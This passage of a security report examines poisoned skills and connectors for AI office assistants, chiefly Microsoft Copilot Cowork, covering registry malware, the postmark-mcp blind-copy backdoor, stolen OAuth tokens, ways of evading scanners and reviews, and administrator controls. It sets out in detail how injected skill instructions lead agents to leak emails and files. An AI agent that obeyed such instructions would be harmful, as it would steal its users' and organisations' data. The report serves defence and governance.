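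These figures do not measure how many people lost data. Xiong and Zhang found that the most popular 10% of ClawHub skills received 47% of all downloads, so one malicious skill could have reached thousands of people while hundreds of others reached almost nobody.

### Mostly credentials, seldom documents

Guo and colleagues classified only 18 of their 703 skills as data exfiltration and 33 as credential theft. These counts understate theft because they put another 609 under malware delivery, and that malware usually steals data once the user has installed it.

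Some of that malware took documents as well as passwords. Trend Micro analysed a version of the Atomic macOS Stealer that attackers spread through OpenClaw skills, and found that it took certain types of file from the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders. If a victim's employer synchronised those folders with OneDrive, the stolen files could have included copies of the organisation's cloud files. However, the malware took the files from the computer's disk and did not use an assistant's access to OneDrive or SharePoint.

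Programmers' computers often hold keys to cloud services and servers. An attacker can use or sell a stolen key immediately, but has to read a stolen contract to find out whether it is valuable. Programming agents also usually run skills with all the user's permissions on the computer, so a malicious skill can access those keys directly.

A fake prerequisite would be less useful against Copilot Cowork, because malware in its cloud sandbox would not find the passwords saved in an employee's browser. A skill could still get Cowork to ask the employee to install the fake prerequisite on their own laptop, similar to how some ClawHub skills showed users a fake error message and a command to paste.

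Two of the skills in the registries more closely resemble the attacks on office assistants. Liu and colleagues found one that instructed the agent to blind-copy the attacker on the user's emails without asking or telling the user. It needed no malware, so an attacker could try the same text in any assistant that sends email. Cowork shows the draft for approval, so an employee might notice the extra recipient there.

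The other skill edited PowerPoint presentations and then ran a "backup" script that uploaded the finished file to an outside server. Zhao and colleagues use it as their main example of a malicious skill. Liu and colleagues describe what seems to be the same attack, in a near-exact copy of a legitimate skill, with three lines added.

The PowerPoint skill looks like a real case of office-file theft, but it may have been a researcher's test. In the version Zhao and colleagues examined, the server's name includes the word "skillject", and Liu and colleagues list theirs as "Full Upload Injected PPTX". Schmotz and colleagues also put a backup instruction in a presentation skill for their *Skill-Inject* benchmark. Neither registry study identifies a victim.

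### An email connector that changed in an update

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their software. In September 2025 a developer published a connector called postmark-mcp on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. Postmark was not involved in the package. The first 15 versions worked normally, but version 1.0.16 secretly sent a blind copy of every email to an outside server.

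Koi, which discovered the change, found that the developer had copied Postmark's genuine connector and added one line of code. The connector inserted the extra recipient after the assistant had filled in the message. The model received no hostile instruction that it could refuse, only confirmation that the email had been sent. An employee who approved the assistant's draft would not have seen the extra recipient either.

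Koi estimated that the connector leaked 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It started from 1,500 weekly downloads, assumed that 20% of them were in active use, and counted each of those 300 as a separate organisation that sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi calls the result a guess. Download counts can include repeat downloads and downloads by automated systems, so far fewer than 300 organisations may have been using it. Postmark confirmed the backdoor but did not name any victims.

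It is also unclear how much developers had come to trust the connector. Koi says it had become part of their daily work, but according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September. If those dates are right, all 15 harmless versions appeared within about two days.

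Someone who had checked version 1.0.15 would have found nothing wrong, but the next update would still have leaked their email. An organisation can avoid this by staying on a version of the connector it has checked, but it then has to review each new version itself, including those that repair security flaws. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him, but copies that people had already installed kept working.

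Attackers later used the same approach with skills. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* (August 2026) describes attackers who copied existing skills on skills.sh, a registry run by the web hosting company Vercel, and gave the copies similar names. The copies were harmless at first. Once they had attracted enough downloads, the attackers added instructions to collect SSH keys, cloud credentials and database passwords.

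Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* confirms that the theft worked when its researchers tested the skills. The displayed install count for one family of these skills had passed 1.7 million, but one person can account for several installs, and Zenity could not say how many people had lost credentials. That family was trending on 11 July, three weeks before Zenity noticed it.

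Pinning a skill's version does not help when the skill loads its instructions from a web page. In June 2026 the security company AIR demonstrated this with a harmless skill that told agents to fetch further instructions from a link. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) explains that AIR changed the linked content after the skill had passed review, while the skill file stayed the same. AIR says the skill reached 26,000 agents, a figure that *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) attributes only to the company. Connectors in Cowork plugins have a similar weakness, because a publisher can change a connector's tools without releasing a new plugin version.

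### Stolen tokens from Salesloft Drift

An extension from an honest publisher can also expose data. Companies connected Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft, to services such as Salesforce, where they keep customer records. For each connection, Drift held an OAuth token, a credential that lets one service open a user's data in another without the user's password.

The Hacker News (2025) reported that an attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025. The attacker then got into Drift's cloud environment and took customers' tokens, according to a Salesloft update that CyberScoop quoted.

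Google's report *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) states that, from about 8 to 18 August, the attacker used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. The attacker searched records of customer accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases, then looked through the stolen data for passwords and keys to other cloud services. Google believes these credentials were the main goal. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August.

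Salesloft initially said that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August Google found that the attacker had also used tokens from Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. No one told Elastic, a software company, that the breach affected it, but the company investigated and found that the email connection had exposed one of its mailboxes, although its Salesforce data was safe.

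Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. That figure includes organisations that might have lost nothing. By September, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them, but that count leaves out any that kept quiet or were still investigating.

The stolen tokens gave the attacker direct access to the data, so the attacker did not need to mislead Drift's AI. Neither training a model to resist malicious instructions nor checking Drift for malicious code before installing it would have helped.

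The risk differs slightly for connectors in Cowork plugins. Drift held tokens for its customers' Salesforce accounts, whereas a Cowork connector gives the assistant access to the publisher's service. A breach at that publisher would expose the data stored there and anything Cowork had sent. It would expose the organisation's OneDrive files only if the publisher had its own permission to open them.

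### An AI office suite and the breach at Vercel

In April 2026 Vercel disclosed a breach that began with an AI office assistant, Context AI's AI Office Suite. The suite launched in June 2025 and offered agents that created documents, spreadsheets and presentations. The agents could also use access tokens to act in a user's other applications.

Context AI detected an intruder in its cloud environment in March 2026 and notified one customer it had identified as affected. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' tokens. Vercel was not a customer, but according to Context AI's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee appeared to have signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. The attacker appears to have used a stolen token to enter Vercel's Google Workspace.

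Vercel (2026) also traces the breach to Context AI. The attacker took over the employee's Workspace account, used it to enter the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached Vercel's internal systems. The attacker could then read some customers' environment variables, the settings an application needs to run. Vercel calls the exposed settings "non-sensitive" because customers had not marked them as sensitive, but they could include passwords and API keys. Vercel first identified a "limited subset" of affected customers and later found a small number of additional accounts.

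Both companies confirm that the assistant's access to Workspace played a part in the breach, but they emphasise different failures. Context AI says Vercel's settings appear to have let an employee grant the assistant broad access. Vercel describes a sophisticated attacker and does not discuss those settings in its account. Both problems probably contributed. A token with narrower permissions might have limited the damage even after the theft at Context AI.

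This is the closest confirmed case to the attacks on Copilot Cowork, because the breach started with a tool that could act in an employee's office account. The attacker could presumably have opened that employee's email and documents, but neither company reports that this happened. The attacker also did not need a poisoned skill.

### What the lack of reported thefts can show

As of early December 2026, no victim, vendor or investigator appears to have publicly confirmed that attackers stole an organisation's files through a poisoned skill in an office assistant.

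The lack of such reports is fairly good evidence against a large campaign through public registries. Security companies search those registries regularly and found the early ClawHub campaigns within days or weeks. They would probably have noticed hundreds of skills designed to steal SharePoint files too.

The public record is much weaker evidence about targeted attacks. An attacker could email a skill to a few finance employees without it ever appearing in a registry. Liu and colleagues excluded skills that people share directly or use inside companies. Microsoft does not check the custom skills that employees save in OneDrive. The theft may also look like normal activity in the logs, and an organisation that discovered it might have no duty to explain publicly how it happened.

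Suppose each theft had a 5% chance of becoming public, independently of the others. The chance that ten thefts would all remain secret is then about 60% (0.95¹⁰), and for 100 thefts it falls to about 0.6%. The 5% is only an assumption, and thefts in the same campaign would tend to come to light together. Still, hundreds of thefts would be harder to hide than a handful, which could quite plausibly go unreported.

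Reports of compromises also take time to appear. The attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account months before Google published its findings, and Context AI overlooked the stolen tokens for about a month. Copilot Cowork has been generally available only since June, so thefts from the autumn may not have been reported yet.

Attackers may also have had easier options. Someone with a stolen token can often open files directly, and malware on a laptop can steal passwords that work in many services. Poisoned skills become more attractive as organisations close those routes and more employees let assistants work with their files.

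## Who may add an extension, and who checks it

Microsoft's plugin store has stricter entry rules than ClawHub's, but employees whose organisations use Microsoft 365 don't have to get their extensions there. By late 2026 there were six ways to add one, and with some of them neither Microsoft nor the IT department had to look at the extension first.

### Six routes into Microsoft 365

| Route | Who can add it | What Microsoft checks | Who can remove or block it | Who receives it |
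|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugin from the Microsoft 365 App Store | An employee, or an administrator on others' behalf | Store validation | Administrators, and employees who added it themselves | The employee, or the users an administrator chooses |
| Package uploaded by an employee | Employees with upload permission | No store validation | Administrators | Normally the employee testing it |
| Custom skill in OneDrive | The employee | No validation, though Cowork has a built-in checker | The employee | The employee |
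| Skill shared by a colleague | The colleague who owns it | No validation, as above | The owner | Colleagues, up to the whole organisation |
| SharePoint site skill | Anyone with Edit permission on the site | No documented check of its content | People who can edit the site | Anyone with View permission and a Copilot licence |
| Organisation-managed skill | An AI Administrator or Global Administrator | The package's structure and manifest | Administrators | Everyone, or the groups an administrator chooses |

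Administrators have the most control over store plugins. They can install one for everyone or for certain groups, hide it, or block it. Employees can't remove a plugin that an administrator deployed, but Microsoft lets them switch it off for their own conversations. Blocking a plugin does not interrupt a conversation in progress, so an administrator who blocks a malicious plugin would also have to make sure nobody is still running a task with it.

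Employees can also upload a plugin package to test it, which bypasses store validation. *Restrict who can upload advanced agents and plugins to Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Asböck, 2026) describes a setting that Microsoft added on 25 September to let administrators allow these uploads for all users, limit them to certain people or block them. If an administrator made no choice by 25 October, uploads stayed open to everyone.

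The setting covers only "advanced" packages, which contain an MCP server or an agent that can take actions. A package with only skills therefore counts as basic, even if a skill includes a script like the one that connected Copilot Cowork's sandbox to an attacker. An organisation's older policies on custom apps may still block such a package.

Custom skills in OneDrive get less scrutiny. Microsoft warns in its application card that skills "authored by users or your organization are not validated by Microsoft". Its overview of the administrator controls for Cowork covers plugins, models, browser use and billing, but describes no switch for custom skills. To remove a malicious skill, an administrator might have to find it in each affected employee's OneDrive. Microsoft has meanwhile made these skills easier to add, through a PowerPoint Copilot feature that is on by default. Its notice about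 the feature, *Add and upload your custom skills to OneDrive from within PowerPoint Copilot*, recommends that administrators review their internal rules for user-created skills.

An employee can also share a skill with the whole organisation, using a toggle that PromptArmor found in Cowork's Customize menu. Colleagues may trust the skill because a coworker shared it, even if the coworker downloaded it from a stranger. In Copilot Chat, the owner of a shared skill still maintains and controls it, according to Topedia Blog's *Org-managed Skills in Copilot Chat* (2026). If the owner's changes reach everyone who uses the skill, which is unclear from the post, an attacker who got into the owner's account could affect many people by altering it.

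SharePoint site skills are files in a library on a team site. Microsoft's *Extending AI in SharePoint using custom skills* (2026) told administrators in April that the feature would be on by default, with no switch for the whole organisation. Anyone who can edit a site can write a skill for it. They can also change an existing skill without a Copilot licence, as Topedia Blog's *Manage Copilot Skills in the new SharePoint Site Skills experience* (2026) notes. Someone who can't run a skill can therefore rewrite the instructions Copilot follows for colleagues. Administrators can prevent this by setting stricter permissions on the library that holds the skills. SharePoint keeps earlier versions, up to 500 by default, so a team can restore a skill after a bad edit.

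Site skills can do less than Cowork's custom skills. According to Microsoft's *Extend AI in SharePoint with skills*, they cannot run custom code or connect to outside systems, and they can do only what their user has permission to do. But a skill's user may be able to open files that its author cannot. Microsoft gives the example of a skill that checks contracts and adds the names of invalid ones to a list on the site. A dishonest author could write a similar skill that copies details from a restricted folder into a list the author can read, then wait for a manager with access to the folder to run it. Nobody appears to have demonstrated this, and the data would stay inside the organisation unless the site had outside guests.

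An administrator adds organisation-managed skills by uploading a package and choosing who gets it. The package can contain the organisation's own skill or one from a third party. Microsoft was extending these skills to Copilot Chat in November 2026, including for users on the basic tier, and they also work in Cowork. A newly added skill is on by default in every new chat. Employees can turn off automatic use and call the skill by name instead. When Topedia Blog tested this, the chat showed the skill's internal name, not the display name the administrator had approved.

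Microsoft appears to check the form of these uploaded packages. Microsoft's *Deploy organization skills for Copilot in PowerPoint* tells administrators to correct the package structure or the manifest if validation fails. Its sample manifest gives "localhost", which means the user's own computer, as the address of the developer's website, privacy statement and terms of use. If a package with those addresses passes, the check does not establish who wrote the skill. The administrator has to find that out and read the skill's instructions.

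### What the store checks

Before a plugin appears in the store, Microsoft reviews its manifest, skills and connectors, and checks whether it meets Microsoft's app security requirements. Microsoft published validation rules in its developer guide during the Cowork preview. Each skill folder listed in the manifest must exist and contain a SKILL.md file with a valid header. The skill's name must match its folder and use only lowercase letters, digits and single hyphens. Connectors need unique identifiers and an encrypted web address. Companion files must stay within the size limits and have safe names.

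These rules prevent some technical attacks, for example by rejecting file paths that lead outside the skill's folder, but none of them covers what a skill tells the assistant to do. PromptArmor's weekly review skill, with its five injected lines, could have met them all.

Microsoft's reviewers may well check for more than the published rules cover. Microsoft's *Validation guidelines for agents*, which cover a related type of store app, prohibit an agent's short description from containing hidden characters, web addresses or instructional phrases such as "ignore", "new instructions" and "if the user says X". The same restrictions apply to the instructions that control some agents.

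Such a rule could catch a clumsy injection, but reviewers would struggle to apply it to skills. Cowork's developer guide advises authors to include "Use when user asks to..." in a skill's description, which is very close to one of the prohibited phrases. The body of any legitimate skill would also break the rule.

The guidelines also require an agent's servers to use a domain that Microsoft has verified as the developer's, which links the server to an identifiable publisher. This requirement would have made it harder to pass off the fake Postmark connector as Postmark's own, although the developer could still have published it under his own name.

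For third-party apps, Microsoft also relies on publisher attestation, certification and contracts. Attestation requires a publisher to answer questions about its own security and data handling, and certification adds an independent assessment. Microsoft (2024) requires marketplace publishers to report security incidents and vulnerabilities as soon as possible, and bans products from running code that customers would not expect from the listing.

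These obligations are most useful with honest publishers. Salesloft, for example, had a reputation to protect and a reason to tell its customers about stolen tokens. A criminal would answer the questions falsely, but would still need a publisher account and could lose the listing, so it is harder to publish a hundred throwaway skills in Microsoft's store than on ClawHub.

Administrators can also apply their own requirements. They used to review trust and compliance information for Teams apps and agents by hand. Microsoft (2026) scheduled an automatic evaluation score based on such requirements for general release in late September. The score can help an organisation choose between publishers, but someone still has to read the skill.

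### When a connector's tools change after review

Microsoft's guide for administrators uses an invented plugin, Contoso Analytics, to show how a connector works. The sample manifest lists three skills, the address of a remote MCP server and a sign-in method. It does not list the server's tools, because Cowork requests them at run time.

Suppose the server offers one tool when Microsoft reviews the plugin, and that tool takes a region and a quarter as input and returns sales figures. An administrator deploys the plugin, and an employee signs in to Contoso. Three months later, Contoso adds an input field for background documents. Cowork would get the new field the next time it requested the server's tool list, and the model could then fill it with text from the employee's files. The plugin's package and version number would not have changed since the review, and the employee would not have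 to sign in again.

The description of an input field is enough to change the model's behaviour. Microsoft tells developers to describe every field because "this is what the agent reads". A publisher can therefore give the model new text after the review without Microsoft or the customer necessarily seeing it. Honest publishers also benefit, because they can repair or add tools without submitting a new package.

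Microsoft has been stricter with declarative agents, which are custom versions of Copilot that a developer defines with instructions and settings. The validation guidelines required them to use static discovery, where the package itself lists the tools. A reviewer could then see every tool description, and any change required a new package. Microsoft now documents dynamic discovery for declarative agents as well, with what it calls a "runtime validation layer". The admin center shows which method an agent uses, so an administrator can consider this when deciding whether to allow the agent.

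Static discovery would expose a new input field, but not a change in what the server does with data it already receives. The extra line in the fake Postmark connector was the second kind of change. Koi could find it because users had installed the connector's code on their own machines. A Cowork connector runs on the publisher's server, where outsiders cannot inspect the code. Reviewing the tools can therefore limit what the assistant is likely to send, but the organisation has to trust the publisher with any data it receives.

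Administrators also need a way to respond when that trust proves misplaced. Microsoft has begun to let preview customers allow or block MCP servers in the admin center. Blocking a server stops further data from reaching it but cannot recover data the publisher already has.

### A perfect score from Microsoft's checker

Cowork has a built-in skill that manages other skills and scores them for risk. PromptArmor used it to check the skill that sent an organisation's data to a DeepSeek model the organisation had not enabled. That skill's stated purpose was sorting email. The built-in skill gave it 100 out of 100 and rated its security risk as low.

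According to a comment that PromptArmor quotes from the checker's code, the security scan searches the instructions, reference documents and scripts for phrases that try to override other instructions, and for hidden images that make a browser contact an outside server. The comment cites PromptArmor's own research. Microsoft had therefore built a defence against the type of attack used in the Teams leak.

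The email skill apparently used neither of those tricks. It was a problem because the organisation had decided not to enable DeepSeek, and a scan for suspicious phrases and images would not take that decision into account. A checker would need a list of the models and services the organisation allowed, and a way to recognise when a skill used others.

An employee who sees 100 out of 100 will probably assume that the skill is safe. A short list of the checks performed would be less reassuring but more accurate. The score also didn't help administrators enforce their decision about DeepSeek. On 25 June 2026 Microsoft removed the DeepSeek access setting from the admin center, but skills could still call the model. PromptArmor concluded that administrators could apparently prevent this only by making Cowork unavailable to all users.

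### How well research scanners work

*MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an example to show why scanners miss malicious skills. The skill looks like a tool for fixing remote connections. Its SKILL.md file tells the agent to prepare a bundle of diagnostic information. A settings file lists the bundle's contents, which include the user's cloud credentials, and the upload address. A script then sends the bundle to that address. Legitimate support tools also collect and upload information, so a reviewer who looked at each of the three files separately could miss the theft.

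Existing scanners fail in different ways. Those with fixed rules search for known patterns, so they can miss rewritten code or a harmful request in ordinary language. Scanners that use a language model can detect such a request, but an attacker can include text in the skill that misleads the model. Running the skill in a sandbox shows only what it does during the test, so this method can miss delayed triggers like those that Liu and colleagues found.

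MalSkills, the scanner that Wang and colleagues built, combines fixed rules with a language model. It works in three steps:

1. It finds sensitive operations in the code, settings and written instructions, such as reading a file, contacting a server or installing a package.
2. It builds a graph that connects these operations and shows which data passes from one to another.
3. It searches the graph for harmful combinations, such as credentials that end up in an upload. The language model also assesses suspicious combinations that match no existing rule.

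In the diagnostic example, this lets the scanner follow the credentials from the settings file to the upload in the script.

The researchers tested MalSkills on 200 real skills, both malicious and harmless. It wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones and achieved an F1 score of 0.93. The F1 score combines precision *P*, the share of flagged skills that are malicious, with recall *R*, the share of malicious skills that the scanner flags:

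F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Five existing scanners scored between 5 and 87 percentage points lower than MalSkills. MalSkills' own F1 score, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.76 to 0.93 depending on which language model the researchers tried in it.

A 5% false-positive rate can still create a lot of work, because malicious skills are rare. When the researchers ran MalSkills on 150,108 skills from seven public registries, it flagged 620. They manually confirmed that 400 of these were malicious, which is about 0.27% of the collection. If 1,000 skills had the same share, about three would be malicious, but a 5% false-positive rate would produce about 50 false alarms. Reviewers who kept finding nothing wrong might stop reading the flagged skills carefully.

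In the registries, MalSkills raised far fewer false alarms than this, perhaps because the harmless skills in the benchmark were unusually hard to tell from malicious ones. The 220 flagged skills that the researchers did not confirm as malicious were about 0.15% of all the skills not confirmed as malicious. However, a scanner that raises few alarms may also miss more attacks, and the number of malicious skills that MalSkills missed in the registries is unknown because the researchers did not review the other 149,488 skills.

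Even a scanner that connects every file can't tell from a skill's text who owns the destination, such as the "central server" in Schmotz and colleagues' backup instruction. Conventional malware often has to do something that ordinary programs rarely do, but a malicious skill can contain instructions for normal office work with the wrong recipient.

An organisation could supply part of the missing information by giving the scanner a list of its own servers and approved services. A person could then check any skill that sends data elsewhere. This would probably be more useful in an office than a general score, because the reviewer would have a specific question to answer. It would not help with a skill that gets its instructions from a web page after the review, as AIR's did.

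Attackers can also test their skills against a scanner and revise them before publishing, as the attack-writing agent did in the study by Ning and colleagues. A scanner that anyone can use, such as the one in Cowork, makes this easy. It is therefore reasonable to reject a skill because it scores low, but a high score is weak evidence that a skill is safe.

### Central approval or employees' own skills

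A company could require an administrator to approve every skill. The administrator would know which servers the company owns and which services it pays for. They could also read a skill once for hundreds of colleagues, few of whom could judge a script themselves. If someone later found a problem, the administrator could withdraw the skill for everyone.

But many skills are useful because the person who does the work writes them. Cloud Factory's *How Microsoft Partners Can Turn Copilot Cowork into Their Growth Engine* gives the example of a sales skill that lets every consultant use the wording of the company's best salesperson. Cloud Factory is promoting the product, but the example is plausible. An IT department would not know that wording, and a salesperson might not bother to write it down if approval took three weeks.

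Reviewing such a skill would also add little security if the salesperson wrote every line, because they could have typed the same instructions into Cowork. If a company banned personal skills, employees would probably save the same text in a document and paste it into the conversation. Pasted text can be just as dangerous when somebody else wrote it, as Anthropic's internal exercise with a pasted prompt showed.

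Central approval also makes a reviewer's mistake more harmful. A malicious skill in one employee's OneDrive exposes that employee's data, whereas one that an administrator deploys is on by default for everyone who receives it. Employees may also be less suspicious of it because the company approved it. A department that has to review hundreds of harmless formatting skills is more likely to miss a malicious one.

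It therefore seems better to let employees write plain-text skills for their own use, and to save reviewers' time for scripts, connectors, downloaded skills and skills that employees want to share. Downloaded skills are difficult to control because Cowork can't distinguish a stranger's SKILL.md file from one the employee wrote. The company can forbid employees to use downloaded skills without approval, but it would have to rely on them to follow the rule.

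Cowork can detect the other cases, where a skill folder contains a script or an employee shares a skill, so Microsoft could require approval for them. Currently, though, the setting for advanced uploads depends on whether a package contains an MCP server or an agent with actions, and an employee can share a skill with the whole organisation with a toggle.

Requiring approval for scripts and sharing would have caught the document-checking skill that gave an attacker access to Cowork's sandbox, if the reviewer understood the code. It would have missed the skill behind the Teams leak, because that skill worked through written instructions in one employee's own folder. The organisation's protection against a skill like that depends on what the assistant can do once the skill is running.

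## What limits an extension once it is running

A malicious skill uses the permissions of the employee who runs it. An organisation can reduce what that employee, or Cowork on their behalf, can open. It can also require human approval for some actions and check the audit log afterwards. Unlike scanning, these measures don't depend on anyone recognising that the skill is malicious.

### Restricting the data

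| Control | What it stops | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted site access | People outside a chosen group, and their assistants, opening the site | Skills that members of the group run | Colleagues outside the group lose access |
| Exclusion from Copilot search | Copilot finding the site's documents and using them in answers | Other ways to open a document, since permissions stay the same | Copilot can't help with legitimate questions about those documents |
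| Data loss prevention | Cowork using labelled files and emails that a rule covers | Unlabelled files, and files uploaded into a prompt | Someone has to label documents and maintain the rules |
| Download blocking | Cowork obtaining a download link | Text that Cowork reads and copies elsewhere | Employees can't open the files in desktop Office |

Restricted site access reduces oversharing. Suppose a company keeps salary reviews on a SharePoint site that all its employees can open. A poisoned skill in a salesperson's OneDrive could then read those reviews. If an administrator restricts the site to the HR department, that skill can't read them, but a poisoned skill that an HR manager runs still can. PromptArmor also recommends regular reviews of who has access, which an administrator can start for up to 100 sites at a time. Most of the work is deciding who needs access to what. Restricting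 access is worthwhile even in a company without Cowork, because it also limits what someone with a stolen password can read.

Excluding a site from Copilot search makes it less likely that a vague request, such as one for a recap of the week, brings in confidential documents. But the employee can still open those documents, and it is unclear whether the exclusion would stop a skill that requests one without searching for it. A script might do this by calling the server that connects Cowork to SharePoint.

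Data loss prevention (DLP) applies an organisation's rules about where sensitive data may go. Microsoft 365 handles DLP through Purview, its compliance service. Many of the rules depend on sensitivity labels, tags such as "Confidential" that people or software attach to files. Collab365's *Copilot Cowork reaches GA with SharePoint permission stakes* noted that Microsoft listed DLP support for Cowork as "coming soon" at the general release in June 2026. By November, DLP covered typed prompts, labelled files, web searches and emails sent since the start of 2025, but it could not scan files that an employee uploaded directly into a prompt, according to *Copilot Cowork Governance* (Heil, 2026).

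A rule based on labels also does not protect a sensitive file that nobody has labelled. PromptArmor recommends automatic labelling, which tags files whose content matches known types of sensitive information. Microsoft also plans a control that would keep unlabelled files and emails out of Cowork's answers if Purview has already classified them as sensitive. WindowsForum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) gives January 2027 as the estimated date.

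New data loss prevention (DLP) rules can be slow to take effect. *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working* (Redmond, 2026) describes the delay seen in tests of two new DLP features. An administrator who writes a rule in response to an attack should therefore test it before relying on it.

One of the features Redmond tested stops Copilot from using email from outside the organisation. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) explains that the feature is needed because a successful prompt injection against an executive could do serious damage. It would have blocked the email in EchoLeak. Topedia's *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* notes that it is off by default. Many companies will probably leave it off for staff who spend their day answering customers. KBY Technologies' *Copilot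 Cowork External Email Admin Setting*, citing another site, reports that Cowork doesn't support it yet. It also wouldn't affect a skill, because Cowork loads skills from OneDrive.

Download blocking is the best control for the Teams leak. An administrator can apply it to a site or to every file with a certain label. Cowork can still read those files and use them in its answers, but it can't get a pre-authenticated download link, so PromptArmor's skill would have had no links to put in the image addresses. DLP might not have blocked the links, because a rule that keeps a file's text out of an answer doesn't necessarily stop Cowork from creating a link to the file.

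Blocking downloads forces employees to work on the files in a browser. This hardly matters for a policy handbook, but a finance team may have workbooks with macros that run only in desktop Excel. A block therefore makes more sense for a few sites, such as one with board papers, than for a whole company.

Download blocking also leaves Cowork able to read a document's text. A skill could instruct Cowork to copy that text into a new file in the employee's own OneDrive, then get a link to the copy. The original site's restriction would not apply to the copy, though a label on the copy could also block downloads. Nobody appears to have demonstrated this against Cowork.

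An organisation can also withhold Cowork from the people with the most sensitive access. PromptArmor advises limiting executives, finance and legal staff to a pilot until the other controls are in place. In May, it told administrators to block Cowork in the admin center's list of agents, but Heil reports that this entry no longer controls access and that employees now get Cowork through a spending policy. A policy that gives everyone a single credit gives everyone access, even if another policy limits Cowork to a pilot group. A spending limit also doesn't reliably stop use, because Microsoft checks it with a delay and users can still start tasks after reaching it.

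### When Cowork asks for approval

Copilot's federated connectors exchange data live with another service. In autumn 2026 Microsoft let them change data in that service as well as read it. For example, an employee can have Copilot turn a complaint into an issue in a project tracker or add a comment to a support ticket. Each action uses the employee's own permissions in that service.

Tools that create, update or delete data need approval by default. A card shows the tool, the connector and the details Copilot is about to send. The employee can cancel the action or approve it for one of three periods. Microsoft's own actions, such as sending an email or posting in Teams, follow a different rule.

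| Period | Connector tool | Email, Teams and Office files |
|---|---|---|
| Once | Copilot asks again next time | Cowork asks again next time |
| This conversation | Copilot stops asking about that tool until the conversation ends | Cowork stops asking about similar actions until the conversation ends |
| Always | Copilot stops asking until the employee changes the setting or the publisher changes the tool | Not available: "Always allow" lasts only for the conversation |

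The shorter period for email is sensible, because a poisoned skill that runs next week will trigger a new approval request. It gives less protection within a conversation. Suppose an employee asks Cowork to email ten customers and chooses "Don't ask again" at the first one. A malicious skill that Cowork selects later in the same conversation may then be able to send email without an approval request. Cowork lists such approvals in its side panel, where the employee can review them.

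Permanently approving a connector's tool is risky because the approval also applies when other skills use the tool later. If an employee chooses "Always allow" for ticket comments while updating tickets, another skill can post comments months later without further approval, and customers may be able to read them.

When a publisher adds or changes a tool that can change data, Copilot starts asking for approval again. This would catch a new input field in such a tool, but probably not in the invented Contoso connector, whose tool only looks up sales figures. By default, Copilot asks for approval for tools that change data, so a lookup presumably runs without an approval card. But the search terms can carry text from an employee's files to the publisher, so a lookup tool is as useful to a dishonest publisher as one that changes data.

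Administrators have no separate switch for write access. According to KBY Technologies' *Copilot Federated Connectors Write and Delete Data*, they can block a connector or individual tools, or limit the connector to certain users. The admin center may label each tool as Read, Write or Delete, but the list shows only what the administrator's own account in the connected service can do. An administrator who signs in with a limited account could miss the tools that delete records.

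Windows users can let Cowork open tabs, take screenshots and interact with web pages without asking for approval. Windows 11 Forum's *Enable or Disable Copilot Cowork to Automatically Take Actions in Copilot app* (2026) lists what still needs approval, including payments, messages to other people and the submission of personal information. Even opening a web page sends its address to a server, and an attacker could put stolen text in that address. Administrators can turn off Cowork's browser use, and Cowork follows any list of permitted sites that the organisation has set for Edge.

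### Tasks that run unattended

Heil puts the limit on scheduled prompts at 25 per user, up from five during the preview. Scheduled tasks and tasks triggered by an incoming message run with the permissions of the employee who created them. Microsoft's *What is New in Copilot Cowork* stated in October that these tasks stop for approval before sending messages or changing another system's records.

The employee can override this default by authorising the action when creating the task. An earlier "Always allow" for a connector has the same effect if Cowork still has the employee's sign-in. In both cases, the approval comes before the task has read anything. An employee who authorises a Friday email to a client is approving text that doesn't exist yet. Someone may change the instructions for writing it before Friday, so a check at setup may find nothing suspicious.

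Some organisations may also lose a control they have relied on. Scheduled prompts in Microsoft 365 Copilot have run on Power Platform, Microsoft's set of automation tools. Microsoft is moving them to Copilot's own scheduling system and will retire the old version on 31 December (Microsoft, 2026). The new system works even where an administrator has disabled Power Automate, the part of Power Platform that runs automatic workflows. A company that disabled Power Automate partly to prevent unattended tasks will need another way to block them.

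### What administrators can now require

In November, Heil found no documented setting that forced approval or removed "Always allow", so each user could choose. PromptArmor recommended prohibiting "Don't ask again" for emails, Teams posts, meetings and changes to files. Without a setting to enforce it, that prohibition depends on employees remembering it.

On 7 December 2026, Microsoft announced a partial solution in message MC1583195. A new setting will let administrators choose how Cowork handles email to people outside the organisation. It was due to reach preview customers first and become generally available from mid-December.

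| Setting | A single email | A recurring task |
|---|---|---|
| Allow (the default) | The user confirms it | The user can approve once for all future runs |
| Require approval | The user confirms it | The user confirms every run |
| Restrict | Cowork saves a draft for the user to send | Cowork saves a draft each time |

Administrators can require an employee's approval before Cowork sends external email, including email from scheduled tasks. If the employee doesn't respond in time, Cowork saves the message as a draft and marks the task as needing attention. Under "Restrict", an administrator can list outside domains that Cowork may still email. A supplier's domain is a fairly safe entry, but listing a public email service would let Cowork email anyone with an account there, including an attacker.

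An address counts as external if its domain is not one the organisation has registered in Microsoft 365. The employee's own address is internal, so none of the three options would have stopped PromptArmor's attack from emailing the employee. The options also don't cover Teams, which PromptArmor used in its main demonstration. If the exception for messages to oneself remains, such a message could still leak files at a company that chose "Restrict", even though the company could reasonably believe it had closed the route out of Cowork.

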